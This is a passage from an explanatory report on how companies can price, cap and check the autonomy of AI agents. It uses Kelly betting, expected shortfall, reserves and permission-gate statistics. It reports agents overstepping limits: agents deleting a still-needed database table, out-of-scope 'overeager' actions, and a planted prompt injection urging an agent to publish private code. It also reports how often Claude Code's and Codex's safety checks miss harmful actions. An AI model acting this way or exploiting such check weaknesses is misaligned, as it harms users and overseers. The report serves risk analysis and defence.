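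Parkinson and colleagues simulate a coding agent with a budget of 600 units. When it fixes a failed build, it leases permission to read the code, then to write, and gives both back when it finishes. This uses 93 units, compared with 240 if it leased both for 20 minutes at the start. In another task, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gains access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each before the budget runs out. It can't publish any of them, even after it loses access, because the session's history still counts towards the forbidden combination.

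Parkinson and colleagues chose the parameters to make the behaviour visible, and nobody has yet tested whether agents respond to the prices. The units don't estimate losses, so a company couldn't use them to calculate a Kelly stake. The budget also limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, which is a poor measure of harm when a leak takes seconds. When misuse of an authority can't be undone, they recommend banning that authority outright or requiring approval for each use. That is consistent with Kelly sizing, which has no finite price for a stake of 100%.

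### Why maximize the logarithm?

If two gamblers face the same independent bets and only one stakes the Kelly share every time, the Kelly bettor will eventually be richer by any multiple, with probability 1. The economist Paul Samuelson (2011), in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a reprint of a 1979 paper, accepted this but still rejected the rule. Someone who bets according to their own taste for risk will probably end up with less than a Kelly bettor, but they may prefer this if they dislike the Kelly bettor's bad outcomes enough. Only a person whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling is worth the same, should follow Kelly exactly. Ziemba, who defends Kelly investing, concedes that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct.

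Demski (2021), in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, examines attempts to avoid this conclusion. The argument that repetition itself makes Kelly right fails for someone who cares only about average wealth. They should stake everything on each favourable bet, however many there are, and would not regret going broke. Another argument is that Kelly does best in typical outcomes. Demski imagines a gambler with $100 who bets half their money on each of 100 fair coin flips, at odds that triple a winning stake. With 50 heads, the typical outcome, they finish where they began, so the bets look worthless. But they would have $400 with 51 heads and $25 with 49, an average of $212.50. Planning for the median also ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are.

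The physicist Ole Peters offers a more ambitious defence, known as ergodicity economics. Suppose a coin flip raises wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% a flip, but one head and one tail leave a player with 90% of their money, so almost everyone who keeps playing loses. Peters argues that the average across many players is no guide for one person who plays the flips in sequence, and that this person should maximize growth over time. Demski replies that Peters has to choose which quantity to average over time, and that choosing the growth rate comes close to assuming the logarithm.

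Demski seems to be right. The ergodicity argument explains how a bet can have a positive average return and still lead to near-certain loss, but it can't show that accepting that trade is a mistake. Demski accepts one argument for Kelly that doesn't use a logarithm, which is that no other strategy has a better than even chance of beating it. That could matter to a company that cares mainly about outgrowing a rival. Demski still considers Kelly a decent rule of thumb, because people's satisfaction seems to rise roughly with the logarithm of their money.

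The same dispute appears in online debates about existential risk. The standard example is a button with a 51% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 49% chance of ending it. Each press raises expected happiness, but pressing repeatedly almost certainly destroys the world. Some conclude that maximizing expected value is the wrong rule for repeated gambles that risk ruin. Others answer that anyone who refuses to press the button doesn't value happiness in proportion to its amount.

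In the essay "Kelly Bets on Civilization", the blogger Scott Alexander applied Kelly to technology, arguing that most inventions are good bets because civilization can survive their failures, but that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world stakes everything. Some readers objected that AI research is a long series of smaller bets, and that society can slow down if the early ones go badly. They disagree with Alexander about whether the stake can be split into smaller bets, and Kelly's formula can't settle that for a civilization or a company.

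Kelly can still be a starting point for owners who don't have logarithmic preferences. Eden, Samuelson and Steiner (2026), in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, prove that many long-horizon investors should choose the portfolio a Kelly bettor would choose under probabilities that differ from the true ones. Their result covers investors whose aversion to a given percentage loss is the same at every level of wealth. Investors more cautious than a Kelly bettor act as if bad luck were more common than it is, and less cautious investors act as if good luck were. This happens because very unlikely runs of luck affect final wealth so much that they dominate the calculation.

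One such preference values wealth *w* at −1/*w*, which makes losses weigh more than they do for a Kelly bettor. With a 5% return and a 1% chance of failure, an owner with this preference should expose 54% of capital instead of the Kelly bettor's 79%. A Kelly bettor would choose 54% if the chance of failure were 2.2%. A founder whose whole fortune is in the company might reasonably be this cautious. Shareholders who own small stakes in hundreds of companies have much less reason to be, so the going-concern value is a better guide for them.

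### Letting an agent set its own exposure

An agent that manages purchasing or investments could calculate its own stake. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models do this. Each model began with the equivalent of £100,000 and bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League football season, using real odds and historical data. It had to build a forecasting model, choose its bets and try to maximize long-run growth. Five models played the season five times each.

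All five models lost money on average, from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. The models lost mainly because their predictions were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds. A bettor without an advantage has a Kelly share of zero. The rules required at least one bet on each matchday, but a penny was enough, and in one run GPT-5.4 switched to penny bets after concluding that it couldn't beat the market.

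Bad sizing made the losses worse. Nearly every model discussed Kelly in its reasoning, yet in nine runs the model used no principled way of setting stakes. In seven runs, the model wrote code for the Kelly formula and never used it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function that would have staked a quarter of the Kelly share, repeatedly failed to call it, and then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on one match. Claude Opus 4.6, which consistently used fractional Kelly, lost 11.2% on average but never went broke.

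The test was hard for people too. A human with two years' experience of football modelling made 5.1% from 39 bets, with a 38% chance of a loss according to their own model. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, and one season is a small sample. The AI models date from early 2026, and newer ones may size their bets much better.

Organizations would still need an outside limit with better models, because the accidental bet came from a failure to carry out a sound plan. If the betting system had refused any stake above 25% of the bankroll, that error would have cost at most a quarter of the money. Parkinson and colleagues apply the same principle in their design. The agent sees what authority costs and can choose to use less, but a separate system issues the credentials and enforces the limits whatever the agent decides.

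## What does expected shortfall add, and how much capital does autonomy need?

Kelly sizing limits how much of its capital a company exposes to an agent. Banks and insurers instead ask how much capital a company must hold to absorb the losses its activities may cause. Holding capital costs money, because investors expect a return on it and the company can't spend it on anything else. If unrestricted agents need more capital behind them than restricted ones, the cost of holding the extra capital is part of the price of autonomy.

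The traditional measure is value at risk, the loss that a company exceeds only with a stated small probability. For a year's loss *L* and a level β, such as 97.5%, it is the smallest amount *x* that covers the loss with probability at least β:

VaR_β = min { *x* : P(*L* ≤ *x*) ≥ β }

Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst 1 − β of cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that it equals the average of the values at risk at every level from β up to 100%:

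ES_β = (1/(1 − β)) ∫ VaR_*u* d*u*, with *u* running from β to 1

Suppose ruin costs the example company its $20 million of capital. Under full autonomy, it has a 99% chance of losing nothing in a year and a 1% chance of losing everything. Its value at risk at 97.5% is zero, because it loses nothing in more than 97.5% of years. The worst 2.5% of years consist of the 1% that end in ruin and another 1.5% with no loss, so expected shortfall is 1% × $20 million / 2.5%, or $8 million. With the automated gate, expected shortfall is $0.8 million.

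Expected shortfall needs a careful definition when losses are all-or-nothing. Averaging every loss at or above the value at risk would give only $0.2 million under full autonomy, because a threshold of zero includes every year. Averaging only the losses above it would give $20 million under every policy, however unlikely ruin was. Acerbi and Tasche's formula avoids both results by adding just enough harmless years to make up the worst 2.5% of years. Expected shortfall defined this way also changes smoothly with the confidence level, whereas value at risk under full autonomy jumps from zero to $20 million as the level passes 99%.

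### Why value at risk can hide an agent's risk

In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". An activity that can't lose money must not have a positive risk. Doubling every gain and loss must double the risk. Adding $1 million in cash must lower the risk by $1 million. The combined risk of two activities must not exceed the sum of their separate risks, a property known as subadditivity.

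Value at risk isn't subadditive, meaning that the combined figure for two risks can exceed the sum of their separate figures. Suppose a company runs two agents, each with a 2% annual chance of causing a $10 million loss. At the 97.5% level, each agent has a value at risk of zero. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 3.96%, so the pair has a value at risk of $10 million. The company could remove that risk from its reports by putting the agents in separate departments and measuring each department alone. Expected shortfall is subadditive. At the same level, it is $8 million for each agent and about $10.2 million for the pair, which is less than the $16 million sum.

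Now suppose both agents run on the same model and always fail together. The company has a 2% chance of losing $20 million, which is worse, yet its value at risk falls back to zero. Expected shortfall rises to $16 million, the sum of the two agents' separate figures.

*Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* shows that subadditive capital rules can allow a merger to increase the risk of a shortfall, and finds that value at risk avoids this problem at a suitably chosen level. A company that holds less capital because it pools its agents should therefore check that its estimates account for agents failing together.

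A company with several agents also needs a measure it can minimize when it sets their limits. Value at risk is awkward for this, because it can have many local minima and a search may settle on the wrong one. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a simpler route, using the function

*F*(*a*) = *a* + E[max(*L* − *a*, 0)] / (1 − β)

Here *a* is an amount set aside in advance, and the second term is the average loss beyond that amount, multiplied by 40 at the 97.5% level. The lowest value of *F* is the expected shortfall, and the smallest *a* that achieves it is the value at risk. For the example company under full autonomy, *F*(*a*) is 8 + 0.6*a* in millions of dollars for *a* from 0 to 20. This is lowest at *a* = 0, so the value at risk is zero and the expected shortfall is $8 million. At 99.5% the multiplier is 200 and *F*(*a*) is 40 − *a* over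 the same range. This is lowest at *a* = 20, so the value at risk and the expected shortfall are both $20 million.

If losses are a convex function of the limits, *F* is convex too, so a search can find the best limits and the expected shortfall together without getting stuck at a local minimum. When losses are also linear in the limits, a list of simulated scenarios makes the problem a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed smoothly distributed losses, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends the method to losses concentrated at particular amounts. A finance team could use the method to set spending caps for a dozen agents at once. Yes-or-no permissions, such as access to the backups, are harder to optimize because they can't vary gradually.

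Rockafellar and Uryasev also prove that when losses are normally distributed, the portfolio with the lowest variance for a given average return also has the lowest value at risk and expected shortfall. The choice of measure therefore matters mainly when losses are lopsided, as an agent's are.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its capital rules for market risk. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) concluded that value at risk could not capture "tail risk" and had given banks an incentive to take on more of it. A trader judged by value at risk can earn a steady income by accepting a small chance of disaster and appear to take no risk. A manager could do the same by removing an agent's approval prompts. The committee made the change in *Minimum capital requirements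 for market risk* (2016), and its current rules on the *Internal models approach* require expected shortfall at the 97.5% level.

For normally distributed losses, expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, and value at risk at 99%, the banks' previous standard, is 2.33. Switching to expected shortfall therefore leaves the capital requirement about the same when losses are normally distributed and raises it when they have a heavy tail. That makes 97.5% a sensible level for replacing the old banking rule, but it gives a company with AI agents no reason to choose the same level.

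### Charging the example company for capital

If investors require 10% a year on the capital that the example company holds against losses from its agent, each policy's net gain is its added earnings minus its expected loss and 10% of its expected shortfall. Insurers similarly add a loading for extreme losses to their premiums.

| Policy | Expected shortfall at 97.5% | Net gain per year | Expected shortfall at 99.5% | Net gain per year |
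|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | $8.0 million | $3.00 million | $20.0 million | $1.80 million |
| Automated gate | $0.8 million | $2.40 million | $4.0 million | $2.08 million |
| Review of every action | $0.4 million | $0.95 million | $2.0 million | $0.79 million |

At the 97.5% level, the gate saves $720,000 a year in capital charges and $180,000 in expected losses. The total of $900,000 is less than the $1.5 million in earnings that the gate costs, so full autonomy is the better choice. At 99.5%, the savings come to $1.78 million and the gate is the better choice, even though the agent's behaviour and the chance of ruin are the same in both cases.

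The gate is only narrowly better than full autonomy. If investors required a return of 8% instead of 10%, full autonomy would be slightly better at the 99.5% confidence level. A stricter confidence level does not always favour the safer policy either. The gate is better only between about 98.6% and 99.7%. At 99.9%, its own expected shortfall reaches $20 million, so both policies carry the same capital charge and full autonomy is clearly better.

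The company must therefore choose the level by deciding how rare a disaster it wants to pay to prepare for, and data about the agent can't settle that. A board should choose the level before it sees which policy that level favours. Otherwise, someone who wants a particular answer can pick a level that produces it.

The odd result at 99.9% comes from the $20 million ceiling. The company can't lose more than its own capital, so the calculation excludes any further losses to its customers, suppliers or creditors. If a ruinous failure did more than about $33 million of damage in total, and the company had to count all of it, the gate would be the better choice even at 97.5%. The calculation also excludes the future earnings that ruin would destroy, which were enough to make the gate the better choice under the going-concern rule.

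### Pricing each action against a reserve

A yearly capital charge is too coarse for deciding whether an agent may delete a particular table. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes charging for individual actions. The agent has no credentials and can only propose an action to a fixed program. The program compares the proposal with a "safe default", a less powerful action the company agreed to in advance. It estimates how much more the proposed action could lose than the default, adds a margin for error, and sets the total as the action's price.

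If the price fits within the remaining reserve, the program deducts it and lets the action run. Otherwise it carries out the safe default or refers the decision to a person. The program doesn't return the money if the action turns out to be harmless. It also prices the action again if the relevant data has changed since the first quote. Every action belongs to one of seven classes.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
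|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Looking up an order | The action itself |
| Additive write | Adding a row to a database | The action itself |
| Modifying write | Changing an address | Record the proposed change without making it |
| Destructive | Deleting a table | Log the proposal |
| Low monetary | Issuing a small coupon | The action itself |
| High monetary | Paying a refund above a fixed cap | Draft it for human approval |
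| External commitment | Emailing a customer | Refer it to a person |

Reading data, adding to it and making small payments therefore use none of the reserve. The cap on small payments stays fixed however much reserve the company holds, so a well-funded company can't reclassify large refunds as small. An action that pays money and binds an outsider counts as an external commitment, because the company can't undo it alone.

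Chen's Authority Frontier is a curve showing what share of an agent's proposed authority each level of reserve would release. Actions can carry different weights, so a large payment may count more than a small edit. Chen draws the curve for four environments.

| Environment | Source of the actions | Reserve that releases half | Reserve that releases three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | Simulator with five scenarios | 289 | 651 |
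| Retail service | Replay of 30 published sessions | 576 | 876 |
| Airline service | Replay of 30 published sessions | 1,014 | 2,150 |
| Database maintenance | Replay of 360 recorded sessions | 6,457 | Not reached |

Releasing half the authority takes 22 times as much reserve in the database environment as in the refund one. (Another passage puts the database figure above 8,000, but it also reports that a reserve of 8,000 released 55%, which fits the lower figure.) Chen attributes the order of the environments to how hard their worst actions are to reverse. Refunds have a capped cost, airline bookings involve outsiders, and a deleted table can't be recovered without a backup.

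At one point on the database curve, a 4% increase in the reserve quadruples the average loss. With a reserve of 6,250, no session deletes a table and the average loss is $227. At 6,500, the reserve is large enough to allow deletion, 53% of sessions do it, and the average loss rises to $947. A company that raised its agents' budgets by a few percent a year could cross such a point without noticing, so it should know which action each increase will allow.

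Only the refund environment is a full simulation, with invented losses for wrongful payments and wrongful refusals. In the others, Chen ran actions that agents had already proposed through the pricing program at different budgets, so the agents couldn't try another action when the program refused one. The retail and airline replays also don't measure whether the customer's problem would still have been solved. Their curves therefore show how much authority a reserve allows, but not how much useful work the agents would complete. Chen warns against treating the figures as estimates for whole industries.

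A small live trial let three models propose actions on a real database. With a reserve of 500, the program prevented the loss in all 30 runs. The design nearly guaranteed this result, because the harmful actions cost more than 500. The runs with a reserve of 6,500 were more informative. On a task where the agent had to retire a table that was still needed, two GPT models deleted it in all five of their runs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five. Two companies with the same reserve and rules can therefore face quite different risks if they use different models.

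Chen also offers a guarantee for the reserve as a whole. Suppose each price covers its action's loss except with some small probability, and those probabilities add up to no more than 5%. Then total losses stay within the reserve with at least 95% probability. The guarantee has the same weakness as value at risk, since it limits how often losses exceed the reserve but not by how much. It also holds only if the program prices rare losses correctly.

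### Tails that no record can pin down

A company with 40 years of records has one year in its worst 2.5%. At the 99.5% level, it would need 200 years of records to expect one such year. No company has more than a few years' experience with AI agents, so any estimate of expected shortfall will come mostly from a model of the tail.

Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, argues that finite data can never fully solve this problem. Suppose losses follow a normal distribution, but a company has to estimate their spread from past observations. The true spread may be larger than the estimate, and the larger spreads account for most of the chance of an extreme loss. Averaging over every spread that fits the data therefore gives a much fatter tail than a normal distribution.

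If the company knew the spread of losses exactly, a loss more than five standard deviations above the mean would have a chance of about one in 3.5 million. If it estimates the spread from ten observations, the chance is about one in 3,700. With a hundred observations, the chance falls to about one in 800,000, but the gap between the chances with a known and an estimated spread widens again for more extreme losses.

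In his work on climate change, Weitzman considers the value today of one guaranteed unit of future consumption, which is worth more the poorer people turn out to be. Its expected value is finite if the spread of outcomes is known, but infinite if the spread must be estimated, however large the sample, because the tail then shrinks too slowly. Weitzman concludes that vague estimates of a tiny chance of catastrophe are a reason to take it more seriously, though many analysts treat them as a reason to ignore it.

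Expected shortfall is less fragile. It stays finite in the example with ten observations and becomes infinite only if the average loss is infinite. Suppose the chance of a loss above *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*^*a* when *x* is large. Far out in the tail, expected shortfall is then *a*/(*a* − 1) times value at risk. The multiple is 2 when *a* is 2 and 11 when *a* is 1.1, and expected shortfall is infinite when *a* is 1 or less. A few years of incident data can't reliably show which case applies. If a company assigns even a small probability to *a* being 1 or less, and averages over the possibilities, its expected shortfall is infinite.

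The main reply is that real losses have a limit, since a company has only so much money and even a civilization has only so much to lose. Weitzman accepts that the model needs such a limit and adds one based on how much consumption people would give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. But the answer then depends heavily on that limit, which is presumably very large and hard to estimate.

The reply works well for a company's owners, who can lose at most $20 million, but it is weaker for everyone else. Suppose the chance that a year's total damage exceeds $*x* million is 1/(1 + *x*), which corresponds to an *a* of 1. Expected shortfall at 97.5% is then about $196 million with a damage ceiling of $2 billion and about $288 million with a ceiling of $20 billion. Both figures are finite, but a regulator would need to know the ceiling to set a capital requirement.

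For each risk with too little data to model, the Basel Committee requires a bank to construct a stress scenario. If the bank's supervisor doesn't accept the scenario, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss. Under that rule, the example company would hold $20 million whichever policy it chose, because the gate makes ruin rarer but doesn't reduce the largest possible loss. If spending caps and protected backups reliably kept the year's total losses below $5 million, the requirement would fall by $15 million, saving $1.5 million a year at a 10% charge.

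## When is it worth blocking or reviewing an action, if a miss costs more than a false alarm?

A capital reserve covers the losses an agent may cause over a year, but a person or a program still has to decide whether each action runs. A company can be right to block an action that is almost certainly harmless, because a mistaken block usually wastes a little time, while a harmful action that gets through can cause a loss thousands of times as large.

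Suppose a false block costs *C*, a miss costs *L*, and an action has a chance *p* of being harmful. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and allowing it has an expected cost of *pL*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If a false block costs $5 and a miss costs $50,000, the threshold is about 1 in 10,000.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for automatic classifiers and gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. In its example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment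 if it is above about 4%. The threshold never falls below about 2%, because the bank earns more from approving larger legitimate payments. With an agent's most dangerous actions, the gain often doesn't grow with the possible loss in this way; deleting a more valuable backup, for example, earns no more than deleting a less valuable one.

Doctors use a similar rule, which *The threshold model revisited* traces to Pauker and Kassirer. They treat a patient when the probability of disease is above a threshold. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a 1980 version with two thresholds. The doctor does nothing below the lower one, treats without further tests above the upper one, and orders a test in between. For an agent's actions, human review is the equivalent of a test.

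Suppose a review costs $2 and the reviewer catches every harmful action without stopping any harmless ones. If blocks and misses cost the same as before, review is cheapest when the risk is between 1 in 25,000 and 60%. If the reviewer catches only half of the harmful actions, the range shrinks to between 1 in 12,500 and about 1 in 8,300. When *L* is much larger than *C*, review is worth using only if it costs less than *C* multiplied by the reviewer's catch rate. At the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured among paid testers, a review would have to cost less than 68 cents.

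Asking a person also interrupts them. *PRISM (2026)* applies the threshold rule to an assistant that decides whether to offer help its user hasn't asked for. The more likely the user is to need the help, the less certain the assistant has to be that the user will accept it.

The rule is hard to apply to ruin because the probabilities are so small. If the example company's agent takes 1,000 actions a day, full autonomy earns about $11 per action, and each action has about a 1 in 36 million chance of ruining the company. Ruin destroys a going-concern value of $267 million, so an action is worth blocking if its chance of causing ruin is above about 1 in 24 million. The company should therefore allow an average action and block one with twice the average risk, but no check could reliably tell them apart. It can apply the rule to whole classes of action instead. Deleting backups is clearly far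 more dangerous than the average action and earns almost nothing, so the company can ban it without estimating the risk precisely.

### Why uncertainty raises the best estimate

The threshold rule needs an estimate of the risk, and errors in that estimate are also lopsided. Overestimating the damage an agent might do leads a company to forgo some output, but a large underestimate may leave it unable to pay. The economist Hal Varian introduced a way to score such errors in work on valuing real estate. The score is called LINEX, because it rises roughly linearly for errors in one direction and exponentially for errors in the other. If *d* is the true value minus the estimate, the loss is

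*b*(exp(*ad*) − *ad* − 1)

where *b* sets the scale and a larger positive *a* makes underestimates relatively more costly. The estimate with the lowest expected loss is the one that makes exp(*ad*) equal 1 on average. If the true value has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this gives

best estimate = μ + *a*σ²/2

Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, uses this result to argue that a rational forecast can be deliberately biased.

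Suppose a company expects an agent to cause $5 million of damage in a year, with a standard deviation of $1 million, and *a* is 1 per million dollars. Underestimating the damage by $3 million is then penalized about eight times as heavily as overestimating it by the same amount, and the best estimate is $5.5 million. If the standard deviation is $2 million, the best estimate rises to $7 million even though the expected damage is the same, so greater uncertainty alone can justify tighter limits on an agent.

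*Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* (Christoffersen and Diebold, 1997) explains that the margin should grow with the variance because large underestimates become more likely. It also shows that a fixed margin can be worse than none. If the company added the same $2 million margin for an agent whose damage had a standard deviation of only $0.5 million, its expected loss would be nearly nine times as high as with no margin. A familiar agent should therefore get a smaller margin than a new one.

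The LINEX formula also applies to a small probability if its logarithm has a normal distribution. Suppose a company's median estimate is that an action has a 1 in 30,000 chance of causing harm, which is below the 1 in 10,000 threshold. The threshold applies to the average of the possible risks, which is higher than the median because the true risk could be many times higher but can't be less than zero. On a logarithmic scale, the difference is σ²/2, which is the LINEX margin with *a* equal to 1. If the company is about two-thirds sure that the true risk is within a factor of two of its median, the average risk is about 1 in 24,000, and it should allow the action. If that factor is seven, the average is about 1 in 4,500, and it should block the action.

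Uncertainty is a weaker reason for restriction when the company's estimate is already an average. With fixed costs, the threshold rule gives the same result whether an average of 1 in 20,000 is vague or well established. Uncertainty about the average matters only if large errors are disproportionately costly, as when a loss exhausts the company's capital. Restriction can also prolong the uncertainty that led to it, because the company learns less about an agent it rarely uses. Trying the agent on reversible tasks would let the company learn while limiting the damage.

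A board that adopts a LINEX margin should expect its risk team to overestimate losses in most years. Zellner shows how to infer the asymmetry parameter *a* from the average error, but concedes that one can't tell from past errors alone whether a bias is deliberate, irrational or peculiar to the period.

The exact margin depends on the assumed shape of the loss. Christoffersen and Diebold also consider a simpler loss in which each dollar of underestimate costs a fixed multiple of each dollar of overestimate. The best estimate is then a quantile, like value at risk, and with a normal distribution its distance from the mean grows with the standard deviation instead of the variance. A company can use this multiple to choose the confidence level for its reserve. Value at risk at 97.5% is the right reserve if a missing dollar costs 39 times as much as an idle one, and value at risk at 99.5% is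 right if it costs 199 times as much.

### How strict should an automated check be?

Anthropic's figures for the two-stage check in Claude Code show the trade-off between false alarms and misses. The quick first stage alone blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. The full check blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions but misses 17% of dangerous ones.

Let *q* be the share of all actions that are harmful. Compared with the full check, using the strict first stage alone adds 0.081(1 − *q*)*C* per action in false blocks and saves 0.104*qL* in misses. When harmful actions are rare, the strict stage is the better choice if

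*qL*/*C* > 0.081/0.104 ≈ 0.78

The same method gives the points at which running no check, or blocking every action, becomes the least costly option. The table does not include the cost of running the checks.

| Cheapest policy | *qL*/*C* | Share of harmful actions if a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false block |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Below 0.005 | Below 1 in 2.1 million |
| Full check | 0.005 to 0.78 | 1 in 2.1 million to 1 in 12,800 |
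| Strict first stage alone | 0.78 to 13.9 | 1 in 12,800 to 1 in 720 |
| Block every action | Above 13.9 | Above 1 in 720 |

The full check is the cheapest policy over a wide range, which supports Anthropic's choice for ordinary coding. The case for the strict stage grows as false blocks get cheaper, and in Claude Code a false block usually leads only to a retry. If a retry costs 5 cents and a miss still costs $50,000, the strict stage is better when more than about 1 action in 1.3 million is harmful.

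Frequent false blocks can also halt a session, besides forcing retries. After twenty blocks in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person, or ends the process if it is running without an interface. At the tested rates, false blocks alone would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions with the strict stage, compared with about 5,000 with the full check. An overnight job of 1,000 actions would probably finish under the full check but not under the strict stage. A company could avoid many of these interruptions by using the strict stage only for actions that touch live systems.

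The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The break-even value of *qL*/*C* could therefore be anywhere from 0.35 to 3.4, assuming the first stage's miss rate is correct. But that rate comes from the same 52 actions, of which the first stage missed only three or four. Anthropic found the 52 actions in sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. The false-block rate is much more certain, at least for Anthropic's own employees, because it comes from 10,000 real actions.

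A company also has to estimate *q*, which can change with the wording of a request. *Overeager Coding Agents (2026)* tested agents on harmless tasks and found that removing a consent declaration from otherwise matched scenarios raised Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope behaviour from 0% to 17.1%. Writing clearer instructions might therefore reduce the company's losses more than adjusting the check would.

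Anthropic has since strengthened the check. In August 2026, it reported that the check's miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%, but warned against treating 7% as the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI has a similar check for its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI measures the check's usability on real internal work, but measures its safety on existing and synthetic tests because the company's own traffic contains too few dangerous cases. The check approves 99.1% of the actions that reach it and catches 90.3% of overeager ones, according to figures quoted in *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026). These results don't show which company's check is better, because each company used its own test cases.

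### When the request is ambiguous

Automated checks can do much worse when a request leaves its limits unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's check on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The tasks were deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many targets they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. A user might ask the agent to deal with "my stale job" when several similar jobs existed, some belonging to other people. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which targets the agent was allowed to change.

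The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. The check missed 81.0% of the harmful ones (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used different kinds of cases. Anthropic collected actions where an agent accidentally went too far during ordinary work. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the only difficulty was telling them apart. They also counted actions that the check exempts by design, which made up 36.8% of the total. Those exemptions explain only part of the gap, because the check still missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it examined and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

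Anthropic's analysis of its misses suggests why ambiguity is difficult. In most of the misses it examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to clean up a piece of work may be misread as permission to delete something.

Overall, the check in Ji and colleagues' test blocked 19.0% of harmful actions and 19.8% of harmless ones, so a block gave almost no information about whether an action was harmful. Blocks were more informative for job cancellations, where the check stopped 47% of harmful actions and 11% of harmless ones. Since 56% of the actions in the test were harmful, the threshold rule would favour blocking every action if a miss were at least as bad as a false block. The agent could instead ask the user which targets they meant, which would probably be much less disruptive than blocking the whole task.

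The check was stricter when the request involved a high-impact system. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. This change is in the right direction under the threshold rule, because a larger *L* lowers the threshold. With harmful actions this common, the extra false blocks would be worthwhile even if a miss did only a few times as much harm as a false block. But the check still let through most of the harmful actions in high-impact cases, so a company shouldn't rely on it alone for them. Anthropic likewise says the check is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

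Turning on the check raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%. The share rose from 43.8% to 59.4% for service restarts but fell from 21.9% to 18.8% for file removal. The study used one model, ran each request once, and describes the check as it was in April 2026. Another AI model judged the actions, and it agreed with a human on 44 of the 50 actions the human reviewed.

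### How many actions to review

A company that can't estimate the risk of each action can still choose what share of actions to review. The model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets that share by comparing the cost of one review, *c*, with the expected harm from one unreviewed action, *h*. At the best share, one more review would cost as much as the harm it prevents.

The company can avoid expensive mistakes with a rough estimate of *h*, without finding the exact share of actions to leave unreviewed. Suppose β, which measures how far errors build on one another, is 1.5. When *h* is 0.3 times *c*, the best policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. Reviewing nothing costs only 3% more than that policy, while reviewing everything costs 37% more. When *h* is 0.8 times *c*, the best policy leaves 8% unreviewed. Reviewing everything then costs less than 1% more, while reviewing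 nothing costs about twice as much.

The model has no data behind it, and it assumes that review prevents all harm. If reviewers caught only half of the harmful actions, the best unreviewed share at the higher ratio would rise from 8% to 25%, because each review would be worth less. The formula also doesn't show which actions to review. A company should start with those that have the highest expected harm, which may mean reviewing every large payment and almost no file edits. The book similarly recommends setting a different level of autonomy for each class of action and reviewing every action where the law requires it.

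*When Should Users Check? (2025)* models how often a person should confirm an agent's steps in a long task, but it measures losses only in time, so a mistake counts as the time needed to redo the work. That is reasonable for a badly formatted document, but it greatly understates the harm from an action that nobody can undo.

The data-governance book also suggests a ceiling on total spending, based on Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result on computer security. Under broad assumptions about how spending reduces risk, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects without protection. The example company's expected loss from ruin under full autonomy is about $2.7 million a year, so the ceiling would be about $1 million. The automated gate costs $1.5 million but removes $2.4 million of expected loss, so it is clearly better than no protection. The ceiling applies when a company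 can adjust its spending gradually and each extra dollar removes less risk than the last. If the company can buy partial protection on those terms, a cheaper gate that screens only the most dangerous actions would probably be better than the full one.

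## What does making a model safer cost in capability and compute?

The automated gate checks what the agent tries to do without changing the agent's model. A developer can also train the model to behave more safely, or screen its conversations while it runs. A company that deploys the agent usually has little say in these measures, but they may make the model less capable or more expensive.

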